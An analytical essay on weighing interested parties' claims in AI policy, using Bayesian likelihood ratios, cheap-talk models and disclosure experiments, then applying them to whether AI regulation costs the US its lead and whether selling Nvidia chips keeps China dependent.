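The admission is strong evidence mostly because the company is assumed to make a false one only 2% of the time. If that figure were 10%, the ratio would drop to 5 and the reader's confidence should rise only to 77%. So before crediting a speaker with a sacrifice, it helps to ask what else they might gain from the statement. A frontier lab that warns about its own models may frighten some customers, but it also signals to investors that the models are powerful. Even if the lab is sincere, that benefit makes the ratio lower than the apparent sacrifice suggests.

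A concession made under oath, after the facts are out, deserves much less than 94%. By then a denial could expose the witness to prosecution or ridicule, so conceding may be safer whether or not the whole charge is true. If the probability of conceding is now 90% when the charge is true and 45% when it isn't, the ratio is 2, which takes a reader from 40% to 57%. A reader who had already reached 90% by reading court documents should go to about 95%, because the concession adds little to what the documents showed. Jensen Huang's acknowledgment to senators in December 2026 that chips are being smuggled is a concession of this kind. Its main value may be that Nvidia can't easily go back to denying the smuggling.

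Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a speaker's behavior in other settings helps estimate them. When Microsoft's finance chief told investors that chips were not the company's main shortage, she weakened the case for a bill Microsoft supported. Her statement is therefore better evidence than Nvidia's denial, though the ratio is still modest because she had investors to reassure.

### What a biased expert can credibly say

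Lobbyists also adjust to the discounts officials apply. If officials knock 10% off every estimate, a lobbyist can inflate the estimate to compensate, and officials who notice will knock off more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out where this process ends. In their model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker does not. The expert sends a costless message that nobody can verify, and the decision-maker then acts.

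Suppose an official must decide what share of chip-export applications to approve, from 0 to 1. The right share, *t*, depends on facts that only a chipmaker knows, and the official considers every value of *t* equally likely. The official wants to approve exactly *t*. The chipmaker wants *t* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, here 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share approved and the share it wanted.

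If the official believed whatever number the chipmaker gave, the chipmaker would overstate the right share, *t*, by 0.1, so the official would have no reason to believe an exact number. But the chipmaker can credibly say whether *t* is low or high. If the boundary between low and high is *c*, an official who hears "low" knows only that *t* lies between 0 and *c*, and approves the middle value, *c*/2. An official who hears "high" approves (1 + *c*)/2.

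A chipmaker exactly at the boundary has to be indifferent between the two messages, or it would shift the boundary by switching. It wants *c* + *b*, so that value must lie halfway between the official's two responses:

*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which simplifies to *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the official approves 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At the boundary, the chipmaker wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both approved shares. Below the boundary, the chipmaker does better by truthfully saying "low". If the right share is 0.2, for example, it wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. "High" covers 70% of the possibilities and "low" only 30%, so the company's advice is vaguer when it favors the company's interest.

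More detailed advice is not credible at this level of bias. The chipmaker can credibly send *n* different messages only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Three messages therefore require a bias below about 0.083, while a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. When the bias is 0.25 or more, even two messages are impossible, so the official learns nothing from what the chipmaker says.

Even two messages reduce the official's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, or by 63%. The chipmaker benefits too, because it also loses when the official guesses badly. A company therefore has some reason to accept penalties for exaggeration, which would make its claims easier to believe.

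Crawford and Sobel's model is a best case in some respects, because it assumes that the official knows the size of the expert's bias and that both reason perfectly. It also always has another solution, in which the official ignores the expert completely. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected part of the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

Readers can safely draw only rough conclusions from a lobbyist's filing. Ken Glueck's 80% figure for the damage from the AI Diffusion Rule was credible evidence that Oracle expected to lose from the rule, but not of how much it expected to lose.

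### Claims that outsiders can check

Crawford and Sobel's limits apply to talk that nobody can verify. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts their approach with models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used such a model in their 1986 article, "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties".

To illustrate their reasoning, suppose cloud companies want priority for chips during a shortage, and each can prove how long it has been waiting, from zero to ten months. A company with a ten-month wait will publish its records because they help its case. An official who understands this will assume that any silent company has waited less than ten months, so a company with a nine-month wait will want to publish too. The same logic applies to eight months, then seven, until only companies with no wait have nothing to gain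 from publishing. A skeptical official can therefore learn the truth from an interested party by assuming the worst about whatever it holds back.

A company's silence is strong evidence against its claim only if the official knows what the company wants and what information it has, and the company could publish that information without other harm. Chip orders often involve customers' secrets, so when a chip company keeps its backlog private, that counts against its claims about supply, but less than it would if the company could publish freely. An official could reduce the problem by offering to see the figures in confidence.

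Milgrom and Roberts also considered decision-makers who are less informed or less skeptical. Competition between interested parties is not generally enough to protect them, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side will then want to reveal whatever the other hides.

A statement in a securities filing or sworn testimony deserves more weight than the same statement in a press release, because the speaker may be punished for lying. It still isn't proof, since people can lie despite that risk.

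### When several speakers agree

Agreement can be strong evidence if the speakers are independent. Suppose three people support a claim, and each statement has a likelihood ratio of 2. Together the statements have a ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, which raises belief in the claim from 40% to 84%.

But if all three share an interest and would have said the same thing for the same reason, they may count as one speaker. The ratio is then 2, and belief rises only to 57%. Most real cases fall in between. If the second and third speakers each add a little knowledge of their own, with a ratio of 1.2, the reader should reach about 66%. Speakers who don't share an interest may still not be independent, for instance when they all repeat one forecast of Huawei's chip production.

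*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines a decision-maker who consults two biased experts, one after the other. In this model, consulting both never helps if the experts are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Neither pair will reveal everything in a single round, but opposed experts may reveal the whole truth in a longer debate that allows rebuttals.

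The result for experts with the same bias does not fully apply to AI policy, because a second company may know things that the first does not. It still supports reading a rival's reply instead of a third filing from the same side. On chip exports to China, that means comparing Nvidia's arguments with Anthropic's. Hearings where each side answers the other should also be more informative than separate letters.

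Companies that disagree about a policy can still share an interest in its premise. Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite rules on chip sales, but both sell AI, and both benefit if governments believe that AI will decide which country is most powerful. When they agree on that premise, a reader should treat them as having the same bias.

Sometimes people support the same policy for entirely different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. His example was the laws in parts of the American South that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked having one day a week without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the laws, which the bootleggers could not.

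Chip controls have a similar coalition of supporters, in which people who fear an AI catastrophe or a stronger Chinese military want some of the same rules as cloud companies that need chips. Opponents have one too, made up of chipmakers and people who believe in free trade on principle. Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to supporters of AI regulation in a 2023 essay, but they apply equally to his own side because he invests in AI start-ups.

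The bootleggers' support doesn't make the Baptists wrong, but it is a reason to look at how a rule works as well as what it is for, since the two groups may need different things from it. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new American coal plants had to install scrubbers to remove sulfur even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining companies wanted power plants to keep buying their high-sulfur coal. A limit on emissions alone would have served only the environmentalists.

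The GAIN AI Act's exemption for trusted American companies can be read the same way. Keeping chips from China did not require making exports easier for big cloud companies. Supporters could answer that data centers under American control are safer, and the clause should be judged on whether that is true.

### How well people discount in practice

Economic models assume that people who know about a bias will correct for it. Psychologists have found that people often correct too little, and that telling them about a conflict of interest can leave them worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, contains the full results.

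The experiment had 147 participants. "Estimators" saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from a few feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. "Advisors" examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value. Some advisors earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict. The jars held $18.16 on average.

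| | Same interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisors to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators trusted the advice a little less, but their estimates moved only about $2.50 further from it. They made larger errors and earned less, although the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

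These results are less damning than they appear, because almost everyone underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought people closer to the truth. After disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, and the errors grew partly because individual estimates were more scattered.

A second experiment dealt with that problem by using Pittsburgh house prices, which its 261 participants could judge better. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly after disclosure. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less than when the conflict was hidden.

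Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied two reasons why advisors might exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisors may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it, as the lobbyist did above. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In a follow-up experiment on the first reason, many of the advisors who changed their advice exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back because they feared looking obviously biased. The evidence for the second reason was stronger, since participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

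Listeners have trouble discounting a claim partly because a number is hard to forget. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the person who supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high or too low. Their answers shifted strongly toward the suggested figures, and the warnings made no significant difference. Before reading a company's estimate of lost sales, readers would do well to write down their own.

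Disclosing an interest can also put pressure on people to follow the advice. Loewenstein and his colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice games, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisors gained only if people picked the worse game. When these advisors recommended it, 52% of people followed the advice if the advisors didn't disclose their interest, compared with 81% if they did. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt awkward about rejecting it because that might suggest the advisor was corrupt. They were less likely to follow it when they could decide in private or after a delay, which is a good reason for officials not to make decisions while a company's chief executive is in the room.

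Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect, for example by telling advisors the range that contained the true answer and later showing listeners that the advice fell outside it. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection matters for AI policy because companies mostly make forecasts about markets and rivals, and a bad forecast rarely proves that anyone lied. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also found that required disclosure can make matters worse, and suggest it may be unnecessary when advisors have to compete for clients.

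Cain and Banker add that most bias is unintentional. In the coin experiment, conflicted advisors' private estimates were also slightly higher than those of other advisors, though the difference could have been due to chance. An executive who sincerely believes that what is good for the company is good for the country will say so whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 here too, so readers don't need to decide whether the executive is lying.

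A second opinion was the most useful remedy in these experiments. People took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, but gave it less weight when they saw unconflicted advice beside it. This seemed to work only when people knew which advisor had the conflict, the bias was obvious, and they received both pieces of advice together.

### How much funding changes findings

Medicine has better data than AI policy on how interests affect published claims, because most clinical trial reports name their funders. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, has examined the subject more than once. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, an earlier review of 48 papers found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to favor a treatment and less likely to find harms.

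*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes Cochrane's 2017 update, which drew on 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. The reviewers suspected a bias that standard checks of study quality do not catch.

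A reader can't simply turn 1.34 into a discount. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of new drugs work, and that independent trials favor 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Then 44% of independent trials are favorable. If sponsored trials were more lenient, favoring 90% of the drugs that work and 40% of those that don't, 60% of them would be favorable, which is 1.36 times the independent rate. A favorable sponsored trial would have a likelihood ratio of 2.25, compared with 4 for an independent one. It should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a drug works from 40% to 60%, while an independent one would raise it to 73%.

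But companies could also reach 60% with trials as strict as anyone else's, if they chose drugs well and two-thirds of those they tested worked. In that case their trials would deserve no discount. Both explanations may be partly true, and neither justifies ignoring industry research.

Studies of particular groups of trials are similarly ambiguous. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of those that industry paid for entirely and 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials probably include an unusually high number of successes, which would raise both figures.

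*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reports no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 infant formula trials. This does not contradict Cochrane, because 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 that declared other funding. The industry rate was about 1.26 times as high, close to Cochrane's ratio, but the sample was too small to show whether the difference was real.

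AI companies' policy claims have fewer safeguards than drug trials. Companies don't register in advance what they will measure, and no regulator examines the data behind a filing. Companies' interests may therefore distort these claims more than they distort drug trials, though there seems to be no comparable count for policy claims.

### A short procedure

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. Estimate its probability, and any important quantity in it, before reading the company's argument.
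2. Find the parts that someone could check, and check them or look for someone without a stake who has.
3. For the parts that rest on the speaker's word, estimate how likely the speaker would be to say this if it were true, and if it were false.
4. Put speakers who share a funder, a source or an interest into one group, and give the group roughly the weight of one speaker unless its members know different things.
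5. Read the best-informed opponent, and see which points each side leaves unanswered.
6. Consider what the company could easily have published in support of its claim but didn't.
7. Update the estimate, then repeat the calculation with harsher and more generous probabilities.

The most common mistake is to discount only opponents' claims. A reader who likes export controls may assign a ratio of 1.06 to Nvidia's claim that they help Huawei and a ratio of 3 to Anthropic's claim that they slow China, even though each company's business predicted its position about equally well. Swapping the two names at step 3 is a quick way to catch this. The same test applies to academics and nonprofits, whose reputations or grants may depend on a conclusion even if they own no shares.

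A reader can also easily discount a claim twice. One who would otherwise start at 40% may start at 20% because Nvidia benefits from the claim, and then apply a ratio of 1.06 for the same reason. They finish at 21%, having treated the motive as evidence against the claim without noticing. The starting estimate should reflect only what the reader knew apart from who made the claim.

The arithmetic can make guesses look like measurements. The exact figure matters only if the harsh and generous versions at step 7 lead to different decisions. In that case, the reader needs more evidence about the claim, and further thought about the speaker's motives is unlikely to help.

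A reader who discounts everyone will keep the opinion they started with. If that opinion came from a headline based on a company's press release, the reader is still relying on the first interested claim they heard.

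## Two claims assessed from start to finish

Frontier labs and their investors often warn that AI rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. Chipmakers say that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Each claim compares what would happen under two different policies, so no single measurement can confirm it. The probabilities below are judgements, but a reader who starts from different numbers can still check whether each piece of evidence should raise or lower them.

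### Would AI rules cost America its lead?

"AI rules" could mean anything from a reporting form to a ban. A version of the claim specific enough to be proven wrong is that if the United States enforces existing state laws and adds federal testing before release, a Chinese developer will have the world's most capable model at the end of 2028, and would not have had it without those rules. "Most capable" here means first on a broad index that combines many tests.

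A reader might start by giving the claim a 20% chance of being true. The American lead is short enough for a delay to matter, but China could take the lead, or fail to, for reasons unrelated to American law.

Frontier labs, open-weight publishers and venture investors gain if officials believe the claim. Those who gain if officials reject it include authors who want payment for training data and any lab that finds testing easier than its rivals do. Each would probably take the same position whether or not the claim were true, so their statements are no reason to change the 20% estimate.

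California's SB 53 requires labs to publish safety plans and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives labs 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither law requires a lab to get approval before releasing a model. The federal drafts of 2026 went further, and the Senate's would have let the government block unsafe models.

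The money involved is small. If five labs each employed 100 people on compliance at $500,000 per person, they would spend $250 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $285.9 billion in private American AI investment that Caixin Global (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index. Lost time matters more, but there seems to be no measured estimate of how many weeks SB 53 has delayed anyone.

Chinese developers are also regulated. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, it has also had to label AI-generated content. The assessment and registration requirements are closer to a licence than anything in SB 53. Chinese labs have become more competitive while subject to these rules.

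But the Chinese assessments are largely about political content. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. China's experience therefore suggests that prior approval is compatible with fast progress, but offers little evidence of how much thorough safety testing would slow that progress.

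### How far behind are Chinese models?

After Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026, some American commentators concluded that China had caught up with the United States in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose own report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

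Kimi K3 scored well below the top American models on other tests. The technology site The Decoder reported that it solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90%. In the joint government assessment, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It also never ran its own code on the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest American models did so in about 20.

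Part of the disagreement comes from who picks the tests. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. The model looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which CAISI had fixed in advance and which included tests that nobody outside could train for.

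Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute, which measured only cyber skills, found that recent open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, quotes the institute's finding in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) but did not make the measurement himself.

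In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 measured the gap between Kimi K3 and the US frontier on two indexes and got quite different results. The index with the smaller gap, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
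| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, broad index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, broad index | 4 on average |
| UK institute, quoted by Clark | Two Chinese open-weight models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis's index | About 1.5 |

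The evaluators have connections too. CAISI belongs to the department that runs chip controls and promotes American AI abroad, so it might prefer to find an American lead. Epoch AI's largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, which also funds groups that support chip controls, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the test on which Kimi K3 did badly. These connections are a reason to use several measures. The British institute has less to gain from an American lead, and its range overlaps with Epoch's.

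The gap in mid-2026 seems to have been about four to eight months on broad tests and smaller in coding. It had probably narrowed, but the narrowing began before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the law is a poor explanation for it.

### How long would a delay have to be?

Most of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Judging a delay requires knowing how long Chinese labs would take to reach today's American level. scaling01 estimated that, on the existing trend, Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in about 11 months, with a likely range of 9 to 14. The estimate is rough because it relies on a converted score and a straight trend line.

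Even so, American progress would have had to stop for most of a year before China caught up. Testing before release doesn't stop progress, because a lab can train its next model while the government examines the current one. A two-month test delays each release by two months, but the delays don't accumulate. Labs already work with models that the public hasn't seen. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement.

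An American delay might also slow China down. Catching up is easier when someone else has shown what works, and some Chinese labs may train on the answers of American models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training on the answers of Anthropic's models. If American labs delayed their releases, such labs would have less to copy. How much they depend on copying is unknown, and American officials and labs both have reasons to exaggerate that dependence.

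The best evidence for the claim comes from the summer of 2026, when export controls on Anthropic and the administration's emergency powers held back some of the most advanced American models. Kimi K3 was released during this period, and scaling01 suspects it looked so close to American models partly because the labs were withholding stronger ones while their legal position was unclear. If so, government action shrank the American lead in publicly available models, though the labs still had their better models. The controls were also improvised, without the published criteria and deadlines that a statute could set.

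The United States has a larger lead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. It also finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Rules on testing and reporting don't reduce the supply of chips, but local bans on data centers could and would need a separate assessment.

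### Is China racing toward the same goal?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes the claim that Beijing is putting everything into being first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If it were, it could be expected to exploit any American delay. In a chapter called "The most dangerous fiction", he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

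Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him and largely agree. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programs, and no sign in China's public statements or actions that it intends to reach superintelligence first. They add that much of the lobbying behind the race story comes from the technology industry, and warn that China may start racing if Americans insist that it already is.

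China's conduct is better evidence here than the lobbying, which is irrelevant. The two works also amount to little more than one source, because Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for their conclusion. None of these writers sells AI, but Rendall and colleagues believe that a race could end human control of the future, which gives them a reason to hope there isn't one. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of a Cambridge center co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, who later invested in Anthropic. This connection doesn't explain his view, because Anthropic assumes the race he disputes when it argues for chip controls.

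There is good evidence that Chinese companies compete to build frontier AI models. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet released. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made artificial general intelligence the company's primary objective. DeepSeek is planning a data center of about one gigawatt. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes both countries as still racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about them.

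The Chinese government's behavior is harder to interpret. The German broadcaster DW describes a Chinese strategy of open models built on "good enough" technology, but American chip controls pushed companies in that direction, so the strategy may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. Beijing's decision to restrict purchases of Nvidia's H200 is clearer evidence of its aims, because it gave up computing power now to help Chinese chipmakers later. A government determined to reach superintelligence in the next year or two would probably have bought every good chip it could get, so Beijing seems to be preparing for a long industrial competition.

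Most likely, Chinese companies want the best models, and Beijing wants a strong and independent AI industry but isn't staking everything on superintelligence. This lowers the probability only slightly, since a Chinese company could take the lead while trying to win customers.

### The verdict on rules

The evidence lowers the estimated effect of the rules on China's chance of leading at the end of 2028 from 20 percentage points to about 5. If that chance were 15% without the rules, it would be about 20% with them. The estimate falls mainly because the state laws cause little delay, testing need not stop training, and the lead in computing power would remain. The size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of rule.

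| Rule | Likely delay to a release | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and report incidents | Days, if any | 10% | 1% |
| State laws plus federal testing with a deadline | Weeks to about three months | 20% | 5% |
| A government veto with no deadline | Unknown | 30% | 15% |

The last row depends on how officials would use a veto, which the evidence does not establish. Blocking one model in twenty would have little effect on the lead, but a long queue of undecided cases could use up most of it.

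The risk also depends on whether a rule covers models that labs use only internally. If AI does much of the work of improving AI, a delay in using one model would slow development of the next, and the delays could add up. A reader who expects AI to do that work and the rule to cover internal models might raise the risk estimate from 5% to 15%. Amadori and colleagues describe a view that a lead of a few months at that stage could become permanent. Two of those colleagues, Gabriel Alfour and Andrea Miotti, have campaigned against building superintelligence, but the view they describe is that of people who want to win. Anyone who holds it may find even a 5% risk too high, while someone who expects leads to be temporary may accept 15%.

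### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

The chipmakers' claim also needs a date and a comparison. One version is that American chips' share of the computing power Chinese companies add in 2029 would be at least 25 percentage points higher if Washington freely licensed H200-class chips from 2027 than if it refused.

A starting belief of 45% seems reasonable. Chinese programmers know Nvidia's software and switching is expensive, but Beijing has wanted its own chips for a long time.

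Nvidia and AMD gain if officials believe this claim, while American labs and cloud companies gain if they don't. Huawei wants its chips to look good to buyers, and Nvidia wants them to look threatening to Washington, so praise for Huawei's chips from both companies should count about as much as praise from one. Their statements, like those of the labs, do not change the starting figure.

### What Chinese AI runs on now

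China still depends heavily on American chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the estimate excludes chips Nvidia sold legally.

Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That would be under 4% of the two companies' combined production. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

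The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. American controls restrict China's access to foreign supplies. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could remain at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch based this on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. It expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

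The Horinger site has about 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. A server full of H100s needs roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. China has plenty of electricity, so it can supply the extra power. Horinger is only one site, so it is weak evidence about the whole country and mostly shows how large a leading Huawei facility is.

Even these chips are not fully Chinese. Epoch thinks Horinger uses Huawei's 910B and 910C, and a teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. So China depends on foreign factories as well as on Nvidia, and preserving its dependence on those factories would not require selling it more Nvidia chips.

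### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic. Over a two-hour period, the first word of a typical response arrived after 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens a second.

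These are DeepSeek's own figures, from requests in which stored results covered most of the input. They don't include the share of its traffic that runs on Huawei chips, but they show that a leading Chinese lab can serve real customers on Chinese chips. The same code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has made it easier to use either supplier.

Running a model is easier than training one. According to TechNode (2026), which cites Bloomberg, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips to run its models and has no current plan to train on them. Epoch's figures help explain the difference. Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. But the speed at which a chip reads its memory often limits how fast a model produces text, and on that measure the two chips may be equal per dollar, though Epoch had to assume a price for Huawei's.

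The order also tests Huawei's capacity. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026, so DeepSeek alone would take half a year's output.

The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats this as a claim to check against engineering estimates, which is sensible for any company's account of its own achievement.

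### What the labs wanted and what Beijing allowed

When Chinese labs could get American chips, they used them. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The scale of the smuggling is also evidence of demand, since buyers took legal risks to avoid using Chinese chips.

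DeepSeek's history fits this. *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), a report on the Chinese site Phoenix (凤凰网), repeats the investor Kai-Fu Lee's story that Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers technical questions, and that they suggested improvements to Nvidia's chip design. The report dates the visit to around 2024, and two years later DeepSeek was doing similar work for Huawei.

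Beijing's preferences were different in 2026, when it limited H200 purchases. Those limits are the strongest evidence against the chipmakers' claim, because Nvidia cannot keep China dependent with chips that the government won't let companies buy.

Beijing may change its mind. The H200 was an old design by then, and Beijing might still accept Blackwell after turning the H200 down. It could also be bargaining, or allowing just enough imports to keep its labs competitive while Huawei grows. But in each case, Beijing would be treating American chips as a stopgap.

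### If there had been no controls

China began trying to make its own chips before the controls on AI chips started in October 2022. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates the effort to years before the AI boom. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, but this earlier start weakens Nvidia's argument, if anything.

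The American blacklisting of Huawei in May 2019 made the effort more urgent. The Phoenix report begins there, with Chinese companies realizing that they could suddenly lose a foreign supplier. Without the blacklisting, Beijing would probably still have paid for Chinese chips, but fewer labs would have wanted them.

Yet having no controls would also have helped Huawei. It could have kept using TSMC's best factories and bought all the Korean memory it needed, so its chips would be far better than they are. Limits on chipmaking tools and memory reduce Huawei's supply, while limits on Nvidia's sales increase demand for Huawei's chips. Without either set of controls, Huawei would have better chips but fewer customers, and it is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

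The realistic option for 2027 is to sell chips while keeping the limits on tools and memory. Under that policy, Nvidia might not take much business from Huawei at first, because Huawei can't make enough chips for the buyers it already has. TechNode notes that even DeepSeek's installation depends on how fast Huawei can produce them. Nvidia's chips would mostly add to China's computing power.

The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article that argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch's figures support this. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would be more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The Council also says in the article that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less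 than half of Nvidia's output. That looks wrong, because a hundred times Epoch's estimate for 2026 would be equivalent to 88 million H100s, almost four times what Nvidia is making.

### The chipmakers' best case

The strongest argument for selling chips concerns software. Labs need a reason to rewrite code made for Nvidia's chips, and DeepSeek had one because it could not buy enough of them. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which Huawei supplies hardware and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes it useful. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

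Other companies can now use that work for free, and nobody can undo it. Huawei's cloud business has also begun offering the Ascend 950 overseas, where better software will help it compete with Nvidia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that Jensen Huang has called this kind of shift a "horrible outcome" for America. On this reading, Huawei's weakness is a reason to sell Nvidia chips to China now, while Chinese engineers would still choose them. By the time Huawei has enough memory, those engineers may no longer be in the habit of using Nvidia.

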